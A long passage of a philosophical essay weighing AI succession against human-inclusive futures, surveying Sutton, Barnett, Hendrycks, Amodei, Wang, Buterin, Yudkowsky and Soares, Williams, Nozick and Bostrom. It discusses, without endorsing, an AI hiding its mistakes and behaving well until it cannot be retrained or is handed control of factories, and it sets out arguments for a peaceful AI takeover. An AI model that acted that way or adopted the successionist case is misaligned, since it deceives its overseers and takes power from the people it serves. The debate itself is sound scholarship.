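Doubt about whether the digital minds are conscious can reverse that small difference. If there is a 50% chance that they feel anything, the expected total welfare is 50,000 in the happy succession and 49,500 + 600 = 50,100 in the shared world. On these figures, someone who cares only about maximising total welfare should keep the humans unless the chance that the digital minds are conscious is above 60%.

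It is also unclear what to count. A million exact copies of one contented mind might be a million good lives or one life happening in many places. If a single digital mind could be happier than a whole nation, adding up welfare could favour giving it everything the nation has. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such a being a "utility monster" and used it as an objection to utilitarianism. Minds that are easy to copy could also be miserable rather than happy, and then more copies would make the future worse.

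### If succession is inevitable

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave his fullest argument that succession is inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view that could decide how the world should go. He expects researchers to eventually work out how intelligence works and to continue past the human level. Over time, he argued, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He concluded that either AIs or humans augmented by AI will succeed us.

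Sutton calls these four steps "clear and sure to happen", but people can restrain a technology without a world government. The number of nuclear weapons has fallen since its Cold War peak, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Those examples don't prove that countries could restrain AI, which offers much larger everyday rewards, but they make "sure" too strong. The last step also needs more support than he gives it, because the most intelligent people don't usually run the world.

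Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, it doesn't follow that we should welcome it. Everyone now alive will probably die, but we don't conclude that we should welcome death or bring it forward. Succession could also go well or badly, as Sutton acknowledged to Patel, so he needs a reason other than its inevitability to welcome it.

Sutton thinks finding out what intelligence is would be a great success for science and the humanities. He takes "the point of view of the universe" and describes four great stages, in which dust gives way to stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and living things now give rise to designed minds. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas we would understand a designed mind and could improve it. Sutton also thinks humanity's record is poor, which makes him open to change.

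Patel accepted that succession is coming but not that we should feel comfortable about it. He pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian who was tired of the tsar still had reason to ask which kind of change was coming. He also worried about power passing so quickly to "entities we don't fully understand". If he is right that we don't fully understand them, today's AIs lack the feature that Sutton admires in designed minds. Patel answered the idea that AIs are our children by saying that parents try to give their children good values before the children have power.

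Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. But he said it was very important that change be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his advice not to resist. If succession has to be voluntary, people must be free to refuse it, and many probably would.

### Barnett's peaceful takeover

Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job in the economy, said in an online debate that the term "AI takeover" is ambiguous. It could mean that AIs seize power by force against the wishes of human society, which he considers morally bad. It could also mean a peaceful transfer, in which AIs gain legal rights, trade with people and get hired to run things, until humans have willingly passed most of their power to them. He thinks a peaceful takeover would probably be good, or at worst neutral.

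Barnett is defending a transfer of power that people could live through comfortably. One critic asked him about AIs that break no law but buy up farmland for other uses, so that many people can no longer feed themselves. Barnett replied that mass destitution would be bad whether humans or AIs caused it, but he doesn't expect it. He thinks automation will create so much wealth that people will get by on dividends, welfare payments, charity, help from family, or jobs where customers prefer a human.

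That reply depends on someone continuing to pay the dividends and welfare. People have bargaining power now partly because others need their work. Once AIs do the work and hold most of the offices, they could lawfully and peacefully change the rules on property and welfare, step by step. Barnett himself has described how AIs that begin by serving people could drift towards other values and eventually stop listening to them, and this is still his best guess at how disaster could happen. People who consented at the start of a gradual loss of control might be unable to withdraw their consent later.

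### Hendrycks's attack on utilitarians at AI companies

In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that the welfare argument is more dangerous than the appeal to evolution. He says most people are repelled by the "might makes right" ideology of accelerationists like Verdon, who want to maximise fitness, but utilitarians can promote their view openly because maximising wellbeing sounds kind.

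Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because they think it will be morally superior. These estimates are hard to check, since an employee of the AI company xAI lost his job after posting accelerationist opinions, and others may now keep quiet about theirs. David Krueger, another AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity. He also mentioned the desire for money and the belief that someone else will build AI anyway, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

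Hendrycks worries about how utilitarians at AI companies would choose if they could not have both guaranteed human survival and a vast amount of AI happiness, though he grants that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction. In his example, the public votes to limit the power of AIs. A utilitarian who thought this would deprive future minds of too much might release AIs capable of taking control, and accept some risk of extinction. As evidence that people think this way, he quotes Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher who favours handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Hendrycks calls utilitarian influence an "insider threat" and wants the US government to block it once AI development depends less on individual researchers.

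His evidence about what company staff would do is thin. Much of it is friendships, marriages and past jobs that link them to effective altruism, and none of these shows how a person would choose in his scenario. A government that screened researchers for their moral philosophy would also use a power that most democracies avoid. The scenario is harder to dismiss, because someone who judges outcomes only by total welfare has no principle that forbids gambling with everyone's life when the possible gain is large enough.

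Effective altruists replied to the article in an online discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. The person who started it called the article well informed but rejected its conclusions. Others objected that effective altruists worry almost obsessively about human extinction, and that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs might feel nothing or might suffer. One added that successionists still have to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, because an AI with arbitrary goals would not maximise anyone's wellbeing, including its own. Another replied that an AI could look after its own wellbeing and still wipe us out. If successionists do need alignment, they have as much reason as anyone to avoid a careless race to build AI.

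### Partiality to one's own kind

One participant complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because he dislikes where it leads, though slave owners would have disliked where it led too. Hendrycks does offer an alternative, Eigenism, which holds that each person's care for another should depend on how closely the two are connected. A parent rightly cares more about their child than about a stranger, while still caring about the stranger. On this view, people could give AIs moral consideration without letting them replace humanity.

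*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* raised the objection that if closeness justifies caring more, people might use it to excuse racism or sexism. Hendrycks denies that his theory supports racism, but a participant in the discussion claimed that, by the theory's published figures, a family dog has about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

Moderate partiality of this sort is also too weak to justify keeping the future for humans only, though it is enough to justify keeping a place for them. Suppose a person multiplies each being's welfare by a weight, and gives digital minds a smaller weight than humans. On the figures in the table, she would prefer the shared world to the happy succession if a digital mind's weight was below 60% of a human's. She would prefer humans alone to the happy succession only if it was below 0.6%.

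A defender of humanity could argue that people have a right not to be replaced, however much happiness replacement would produce. A parent who rescues her own child instead of two strangers can defend her choice as permissible without claiming that it led to the better outcome. Similarly, people may be entitled to refuse succession even if the successors' world would be better. A successionist can accept this and still think that we would be refusing something good.

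Sutton answers by questioning who counts as our own kind. He told Patel that we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by, and he warned against feeling entitled to the future because "we are here first". If shared culture and ideas are mainly what connect us to our descendants, an AI that learned from human writing might count as a descendant. But Sutton can't require anyone to see AIs that way, and Patel observed that kinship isn't enough anyway, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand them the future.

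*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such views spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and calling our replacement desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. That may well be true of some believers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Evolution could equally explain why the rest of us are attached to our own species.

### Which readings successionism meets

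If the premises hold, successionism is strongest if "good without conditions" means *good in itself*. A world of conscious, flourishing AIs would not need human beneficiaries to be valuable. It would also satisfy Korsgaard's requirement that whatever is good must be good for someone, because it would be good for the AIs. A Kantian would ask whether the AIs had good wills, but Kant's standard applies to all rational beings, so being made of silicon would not disqualify them.

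The future would still not be *good in every form*. Faggella rules out unworthy successors, Barnett rules out violent ones, and the welfare argument rules out those that suffer or feel nothing. Only someone who valued intelligence or fitness no matter what it was used for could approve of every successor. The future would also not be *good by every standard*, because people who think humanity's survival matters in its own right can reject it without being mistaken about AI.

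If "good without conditions" means *good at any risk*, successionists differ from other people mainly in what they count as a disaster. In the earlier comparison, C refused to go ahead because of a 60% chance of catastrophe. Suppose C now decides that half of those catastrophes would leave happy successors whose world is worth +100. The expected value becomes 40 + 30 − 30 = +40, and C goes ahead, although the danger to people has not changed. C would still refuse if the successors were likely enough to feel nothing.

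## The case that a transformed future is good only on conditions

Most people who argue in public about advanced AI want a future with humans in it, and many of them think it could be a very good one, provided certain things happen first. This group includes the heads of AI companies and people who want the law to stop those companies. They mostly accept the score of +100 that A and C gave to flourishing in the earlier comparison, but they disagree about how likely flourishing is and what would make it likelier.

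### What Amodei expects if everything goes right

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes in detail what a world with "powerful AI" could look like if "everything goes right". He leaves aside whether and when such AI will arrive. By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

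Amodei doesn't expect the geniuses to transform everything overnight. He thinks extra intelligence will help little wherever something else is scarce, just as more pilots would help little in an air force that has run out of planes. Cells grow at their own speed, particle physicists lack data that only a bigger accelerator could give them, and laws and habits change slowly.

In biology, he guesses that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years after they first became possible, so he thinks more talent could multiply the rate by ten. That would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of earlier ones.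 He expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, thinks cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more, and suggests that people might live to 150. By the same reasoning, he thinks medicine could cure most mental illness.

Amodei is less confident about benefits that depend on how people behave. He says it would be "a terrible moral failure" if rich countries gained the benefits of AI and poor ones got little, and he guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for developing economies is growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000, income per head would reach roughly $12,400 after ten years of such growth, close to China's level, but only about $5,000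 after five. Catching up would therefore take most of a decade of growth at twice the rate that the fastest-growing East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century.

He sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour peace and democracy, since dictators can use it for propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to take the lead by scaling up AI quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries, and then to share the benefits with countries that support it. He expects the present economy to stop making sense once AI becomes cheap and good at nearly everything, and he doesn't claim to know what should replace it. He grants that even if all of this went well, some people might not want the result, because it "embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with".

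### From scaling quickly to slowing down

Amodei turned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He groups them into five kinds: AI systems that act against human interests, the use of AI to cause mass destruction, its use to seize power, economic disruption, and the side effects of rapid change. He calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" and finds it "deeply unclear" whether our institutions are mature enough for it. According to Lockwood's excerpts, he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that his remedies included training models on a written "constitution" of values, monitoring them constantly, and legally requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He still believed humanity would get through the transition, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*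 (2026).

By September he had decided that these precautions needed more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried about the Hugging Face attack and about AI's growing part in AI research. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he accepts that AI will probably help to build better AI, but predicts that constraints such as scarce data and slow experiments will limit the effect on the rest of science. Two years later he emphasizes instead that self-improvement could outrun people's ability to control AI, and wants companies to pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The two claims are compatible, and if slow experiments hold back medicine more than AI research, AI could become dangerous years before it helps to produce cures.

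Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has committed to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to slow down made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

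In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes laws that include "speed limits" to prevent full self-improvement. He opposes a halt, partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Amodei's picture of success has hardly changed since 2024. He still expects cures for most major diseases, abundance and a renaissance of democracy, but he has changed his mind about how much time people need to make success likely. He also still wants democracies to stay ahead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. This makes the third step of his plan harder, because he is asking China's government to cooperate while wanting to hold back its AI industry. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has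 Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

Amodei also says that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on the choices people make, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that the right choices can make it "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The objection seems right, because choices could matter enormously and still leave the risk high. If careless developers faced a 90% chance of catastrophe and careful ones a 30% chance, 30% would still be far too high for most people. One company's care also doesn't determine what its rivals do, so Amodei relies on a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on others to copy them.

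### Wang's objection to a handover

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, states a condition that better safety practices alone would not meet. NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) reports that he posted it on 22 November 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. Nobody had yet verified the proof. In extracts published in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang argues that models now lack practical know-how and experimentation more than intelligence, and that research could soon outpace human understanding. He finds it hard to imagine people controlling either unconstrained self-improvement or a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than humans in every field.

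Wang concludes that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and wants technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment". Matthew Barnett, who defends a peaceful AI takeover, would accept a transfer of power if people agreed to it bit by bit. Wang apparently wouldn't, because people would still lose their power even if they gave it up willingly. Wang also calls it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe.

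If Wang is right about control, his condition seems to rule out building the most capable systems until someone finds a way to control them. He doesn't draw that conclusion. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who complained that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or ask the government to intervene. Fithian would stop training new frontier models immediately, negotiate with China to make the halt international, and let society decide what to do next. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist.

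In a follow-up, Wang said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants every lab to devote most of its computing power to serving people rather than to self-improvement. Zuckerberg's own condition concerns the balance of power. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes an August essay in which Zuckerberg calls extreme concentration of power "inherently problematic" and proposes "delivering superintelligence to everyone".

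### Buterin on attack and defence

Giving everyone superintelligence also gives them new ways to attack. Whether people could live with that depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, bases his position on this balance. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), published six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, he agrees that technology has mostly been very good for people, but denies that the pursuit of profit will select the right technologies. He calls his alternative *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, and says the "d" can also stand for decentralisation and democracy.

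When attack is easier than defence, people can either live in constant danger or submit to a ruler strong enough to watch everyone. Small groups can be safe without ruling anyone else when defence is easier. One of Buterin's examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and whose local governments have kept a lot of power. Easier defence would help meet two conditions together, because it would make catastrophe less likely without concentrating power.

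Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people from disease, such as better ventilation, ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines. He also wants technologies that make energy and communications harder to cut off. He favours defences against hackers, including more secure software and hardware, and cryptography that lets people prove something about themselves without revealing anything else. He also wants tools that help people judge what is true, such as prediction markets and the notes that users attach to misleading posts on social media.

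Defence can work without a powerful authority, as it can against disease. Suppose each person who catches a laboratory-made virus would infect three others. If clean air and ultraviolet light prevent 70% of those infections, each case leads to only 0.9 new cases on average, and the outbreak dies out no matter who released the virus. So nobody has to search every laboratory or decide whom to trust with biology.

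But many technologies help attackers as well as defenders. A program that finds flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner. Defences can also spread more slowly than attacks, since air filters have to be installed in millions of buildings, while an attacker can copy a program in seconds. And a superintelligence might invent an attack that no one had thought to prepare for.

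Buterin treats AI as a special case because it could displace humans as the dominant species. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he accepts that speeding up defence may not be enough if superintelligence is only a few years away. He would first make people legally liable for harm that AI does. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running, and each approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use it to favour an ally. Even so, whoever controlled these approvals would have a great deal of power, which d/acc is meant to avoid.

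### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, step by step

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, who now runs it, think no defence would hold against a superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone, whatever its makers intend.

They start by arguing that machines can surpass humans at predicting and steering events. Nothing about a brain makes it the best possible thinker, and engineers can make computers faster and copy their software. General-purpose models have improved at mathematics and science, which has weakened the objection that superhuman skill at chess is little evidence about a machine that is good at everything. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, an otherwise critical review, calls the case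 for a superintelligence's power the strongest part of the book.

Yudkowsky and Soares then point out that developers don't design an AI's mind part by part. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that developers start with billions of random numbers, which an automated process adjusts billions of times until the outputs are good. The result works, but nobody understands it well enough to write a goal into the numbers or check what goal is there. Yet people often make things reliable before they understand them, as doctors did with many drugs, and researchers are learning to look inside models. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a drug trial shows only what happens to patients like those in the trial, while a superintelligence would face situations that nobody could have tested.

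Some argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as if it wants things. An AI that gives up at the first obstacle scores badly, so training favours persistence. But a persistent AI could work on a task for weeks and still stop when told to. Amodei has accused pessimists of relying on a "hidden assumption" that AI would pursue a single narrow goal. A participant in *on the adolescence of technology*, an online discussion of his essay, replied that pessimists have argued carefully for this conclusion rather than merely assuming it.

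The next claim is that the AI will have the wrong goals. Evolution selected humans for having offspring and gave us a taste for energy-rich food, yet we invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Many different goals would have produced the same behaviour in our ancestors' environment, and the same is true of an AI in training. The comparison is imperfect, because evolution couldn't look ahead or inspect a brain, while developers can do both to some extent and can retrain a model that misbehaves. How much this helps depends on whether they can see the AI's mistakes, and a model that understood its situation might hide them by behaving well until nobody could retrain it.

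Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with strange goals would have no reason to keep people alive. Even without hating people, it could use up the resources they need, or kill them to prevent them from building a rival. But the AI might care about people slightly, as one of many things it learned from human writing. Since the Earth is a tiny part of the resources within a superintelligence's reach, even slight concern might be enough for it to spare them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the AI would care about people as they are and about giving them lives they would want. An AI that liked contented humans might prefer to make something easier to keep contented.

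They also argue that people would lose a fight with a superintelligence, just as you can predict that the best chess program will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. But chess players start with the same pieces, while an AI would start with no army or factories and would need time for the physical experiments that Amodei describes. People might also have other AIs on their side. Still, an AI could overcome many of these disadvantages by being helpful until people gave it control of factories.

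Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from all this that people will get only one try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive to learn from this one. Amodei's hopes depend on this being wrong. In his view, if AI improves gradually, weaker systems will fail first without killing everyone, and researchers can apply the lessons to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI weak enough to study safely differs from a dangerous one in the way that matters most, because it can't yet overpower humanity. This seems to be their main disagreement with Amodei. A minor accident wouldn't settle it, because the accident could be a useful lesson or a sign that the method doesn't work.

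Small differences of opinion about each step add up. If someone gives each of the seven steps a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all seven hold is 48%. At 99% per step it is 93%, and at 70% it is 8%. The book's title is justified only if the overall chance is close to the highest of these figures. A ban could make sense at a much lower chance, though that alone wouldn't show that people should stop now. The Argument's reviewer wanted the book to spell out and defend the assumptions that lead to that conclusion.

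### Would Yudkowsky and Soares ever build it?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) summarises their proposal as a global treaty, with no end date, banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. He notes in a footnote that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, "after some presumably very long delay". They have suggested creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide humanity through the transition.

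A 2024 statement by MIRI supports the first part of his remark. It says that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic", and that humanity should build them only once it knows how to do so safely. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes the statement and complains that the book doesn't convey this view, so an ordinary reader would think nobody should ever build superintelligence. The article also claims that the book's authors want superintelligence as soon as possible. That is compatible with Bostrom's "very long delay" if they want it as soon as it is safe and expect safety to take a very long time. MIRI's statement sets no minimum wait, so its condition would be met in five years if someone found a reliable method by then.

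Yudkowsky, Soares and Amodei agree that a transformed future could be very good, and that people must first learn to build AI safely. Amodei thinks a slower industry can learn this while it continues to build, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the industry has to stop. Bostrom models how long to wait by weighing the safety gained against the people who die in the meantime.

### The conditions side by side

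Some entries below are explicit demands, and others follow from what each person proposes.

| Condition | Amodei | Wang | Buterin | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control or alignment | Developers align models, and outsiders check | Humans keep control, with no unconstrained self-improvement | Humans keep real agency, and defences limit what any AI can do | A method that works the first time |
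| Shared benefits | Poor countries share in cures and growth | All humans gain agency | Everyone can use the defensive tools | Secondary to survival |
| Spread of power | Democracies lead and widen their coalition | No handover to AI | No single state, company or AI dominates | No country or company may build superintelligence |
| Consent | Society has a say, and individuals may opt out | A deliberate choice to leave the "default path" | People can be safe without submitting to a protector | Governments agree to a treaty |
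| Room to correct mistakes | Progress slow enough for safety work to keep up | Progress that people can understand and monitor | A way to cut computing power for a year or two | None after launch, so people must stop before it |

Only the first row has a serious entry from everyone, and even there they set different conditions. Wang's condition would not be met if a perfectly benevolent AI ran society, although such an AI might count as aligned.

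Some of the conditions also conflict. A coalition strong enough to set the terms for introducing powerful AI gives people outside it little chance to refuse. A ban works only if someone can inspect data centres in every country, which requires the kind of authority Buterin wants to avoid. Requiring consent might conflict with all the other conditions, since voters could choose to move fast or to share nothing with poor countries.

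A good future may depend on several conditions holding, as Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction does. If each of the five conditions independently had a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be about 59%. The conditions are probably not independent, though. The chance could be higher, because an aligned AI could help people share wealth and defend themselves, or lower, if whoever controlled the AI kept the benefits.

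### If every condition held

Kant's treatment of happiness suggests that a future that met all five conditions would still be good only because it met them. Kant thought happiness was good only when accompanied by a good will. Similarly, cures and wealth might be good in a free society but worth much less, or even harmful, if a dictator seized the machines that provide them.

An optimist could instead count the conditions as part of the future being judged. A world with aligned AI, shared wealth, dispersed power, consent and room for correction would then be good without further conditions, if the list were complete. But the list is incomplete, because the people in that world might still vote freely to keep billions of conscious digital minds in misery, or might have everything they asked for and find nothing worth doing. The optimist could add a condition for each problem, but a list long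 enough to exclude every bad future would reduce the claim to saying that a future with nothing wrong with it is good.

The reason for wanting each condition also matters. Someone who wants control over AI only because it makes cures and peace more likely could call a healthy, peaceful world good in itself. Someone who values human agency for its own sake, as Wang seems to, would think something was missing from an equally healthy and peaceful world run by an AI. Consent can matter in the same way, since two worlds could be alike in every present detail even though people chose one and had the other forced on them.

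Room to correct mistakes is the hardest condition to reconcile with calling a future good unconditionally. If people can change anything about their world, they can also make it worse, so a future that stays open to correction isn't guaranteed to stay good. MacAskill's *viatopia* is a state from which society could reach a nearly ideal future, but might not. Amodei hopes that democracies may turn their lead in AI into a "durable advantage". A more durable advantage would make it harder for anyone else to correct the democracies' mistakes.

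## The case that success itself would cost what matters

Aligned AI, shared wealth and free consent would satisfy most people who think a transformed future would be good only under certain conditions. Some philosophers and religious thinkers would still object because, like B in the earlier comparison, they doubt that the intended result is worth much. Safer AI would do little to change their minds. Several of them wrote about long life, happiness or genetic enhancement without considering AI, so their arguments apply only if a transformed world would have the feature they object to.

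### Williams on endless life

Amodei suggests that AI could help people live to 150, and some who share his hopes want no upper limit. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams argued that nobody should want to live forever. He took his title from Karel Čapek's play about Elina Makropulos, who drinks an elixir of life and stays 42 years old for 300 years. By then she is bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose and dies.

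Williams thought that we usually have reason to avoid death because it frustrates what he called *categorical desires*, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. These desires give us a reason to stay alive, while others, like the desire to be warm, matter only if we are going to be alive anyway. An immortal, however, would need categorical desires that never ran out.

If Elina's character stays much the same, everything that could happen to her and matter to someone like her will eventually have happened. If her character changes enough to keep life fresh, the person alive in a thousand years may not be her, or may care about nothing she cares about now. In either case, she has no reason today to want that life.

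The philosopher John Martin Fischer answered the first half of the dilemma by pointing out that many pleasures return after a rest. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove she can may never want to climb it again, but people don't finish with music or good company in that way. As for the second half, people already change enormously. A ten-year-old girl cares little about most of what she will love at seventy, but she still has good reason to want to reach seventy.

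Critics also accuse Williams of holding immortal lives to a stricter standard than mortal ones, since we call a life of eighty years good even if parts of it are dull. Gorman reads Williams in a way that avoids this charge, but concludes that this reading supports only the weaker claim that, although some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Tsuruta goes further in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* and argues that an immortal life can be desirable. According to *Immortality and Meaning* (2009), neither side has firm grounds for its claims. That seems fair, since nobody has lived even half as long as Elina.

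Choosing immortality is also less risky if one can stop. Elina's elixir wore off, and she was free not to take more. If people could live forever but were allowed to end their lives, someone who chose wrongly might endure some tedious decades, but not an eternity of tedium.

Williams thought boredom could be close to a perception, an accurate response to how little one's surroundings still offer. If so, curing Elina's boredom in a transformed world, perhaps with a drug, would leave her situation as poor as before and stop her from noticing.

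### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick challenged the idea that nothing matters except how life feels. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your brain and feel exactly as if you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose your next two years of experiences, but while inside you wouldn't know about the tank. If the idea were true, you would have no reason to refuse to plug in.

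Nozick thought we have three reasons to refuse the machine. We want to do certain things, as well as experience doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine limits us to a reality that people have made, and cuts us off from any deeper one.

Nozick then added a *transformation machine*, which would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a *result machine*, which would produce in the real world any result that you would have produced. People who used all three machines would have happiness, fine characters and real achievements, but Nozick was still disturbed that the machines would live their lives for them. A helpful superintelligence that could edit brains would come close to combining the transformation and result machines.

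In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the first thought experiment by asking students to suppose that they were already in such a machine and could leave for their real lives. Nearly half preferred to stay. People who refuse to enter the machine may therefore do so partly because they are attached to the life they have. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, can add that people fear the machine might break down. These replies make it doubtful that contact with reality always outweighs happiness. But anyone who would give up even a little happiness to have real friends thinks that something besides feelings matters.

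### What people would do in a solved world

The result machine raises the central question of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024). Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. They then live in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort and technology can reshape human nature at will. He calls the difficulty "the problem we will face after we have solved all the other problems" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Deep Utopia*).

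Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia* explains Bostrom's distinction between *shallow redundancy* and *deep redundancy*. In shallow redundancy, machines take over people's jobs. A carpenter who loses her job can still build the cradle her grandson needs and get better at carpentry by practising. Bostrom finds this problem relatively superficial. He thinks a society could solve it with a culture of leisure that teaches people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature, food and conversation, and he gives historical examples.

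In deep redundancy, a person's effort loses its point outside work too, because a machine could better achieve any result she wants, including improving herself. If she wants to make a cradle, a machine can make a better one in an instant. She need not practise, because AI can edit the skill into her brain, or exercise, because tiny robots can condition her muscles while she sleeps.

The carpenter could answer that her grandson should have a cradle made by his grandmother. A machine can't make one, and much of friendship and family life also depends on who does something. But her grandson might prefer the machine's better cradle, which would weaken her answer.

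Bostrom is optimistic overall, partly because people in a solved world could enjoy intense pleasure and beauty with minds better able to appreciate them. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* arranges his other suggestions by how strict a person is about what counts as cheating:

| What the person asks for | What Bostrom suggests | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and a sense of meaning | Safe, direct stimulation of the brain | The sense of meaning may be mistaken, as in Nozick's tank |
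| Something worth attending to | Art, known scientific truths, a cup of tea | Over a billion years, even art might run out |
| Challenge and possible failure | Sports, games, climbing Everest on foot | Perfect prediction could spoil the contest |
| Making a difference to someone | A friend who agrees to be sad unless you climb Everest | The need looks contrived |
| A difference that nobody arranged | Religious ritual, or honouring an ancestor's wishes | People might learn which religion, if any, is true |

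Bostrom also uses the tea example to reply to Williams. He suggests that a person's 162,330th cup, on her 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier. He also suggests that people who were running out of art could learn to care about ever finer differences.

Bostrom's examples of challenge depend on rules that people choose to keep. People still value climbing a high summit on foot, even though they could hire a helicopter to reach it. Astral Codex Ten's review questions whether sport would survive complete knowledge. If a computer could calculate from your genes and training exactly how much you would lift in a year, a weightlifting contest would mostly reward whoever never missed a session. The review is more favorable about Bostrom's brief references to zones where utopia doesn't apply and a climber who falls really dies. Someone would have to decide whether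 to rescue a dying climber who had changed his mind, and the review points out that politics, which Bostrom barely discusses, could therefore remain a source of purpose.

Bostrom also considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that people whose efforts are redundant would fail this test. He then asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people in a solved world could do better than we can. His own theory of meaning allows for this, but Hammerton complains that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals.

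Hammerton also finds no account of how to weigh pleasure against meaning, though Bostrom's optimism depends heavily on one. Suppose, for illustration, that a good life today scores 40 for enjoyment and 40 for purpose, while a life in the solved world scores 100 and 0. If we add the scores, life in the solved world is better, by 100 to 80. But if each is worth something only in combination with the other, we should multiply them, and then today's life scores 1,600 and life in the solved world scores 0.

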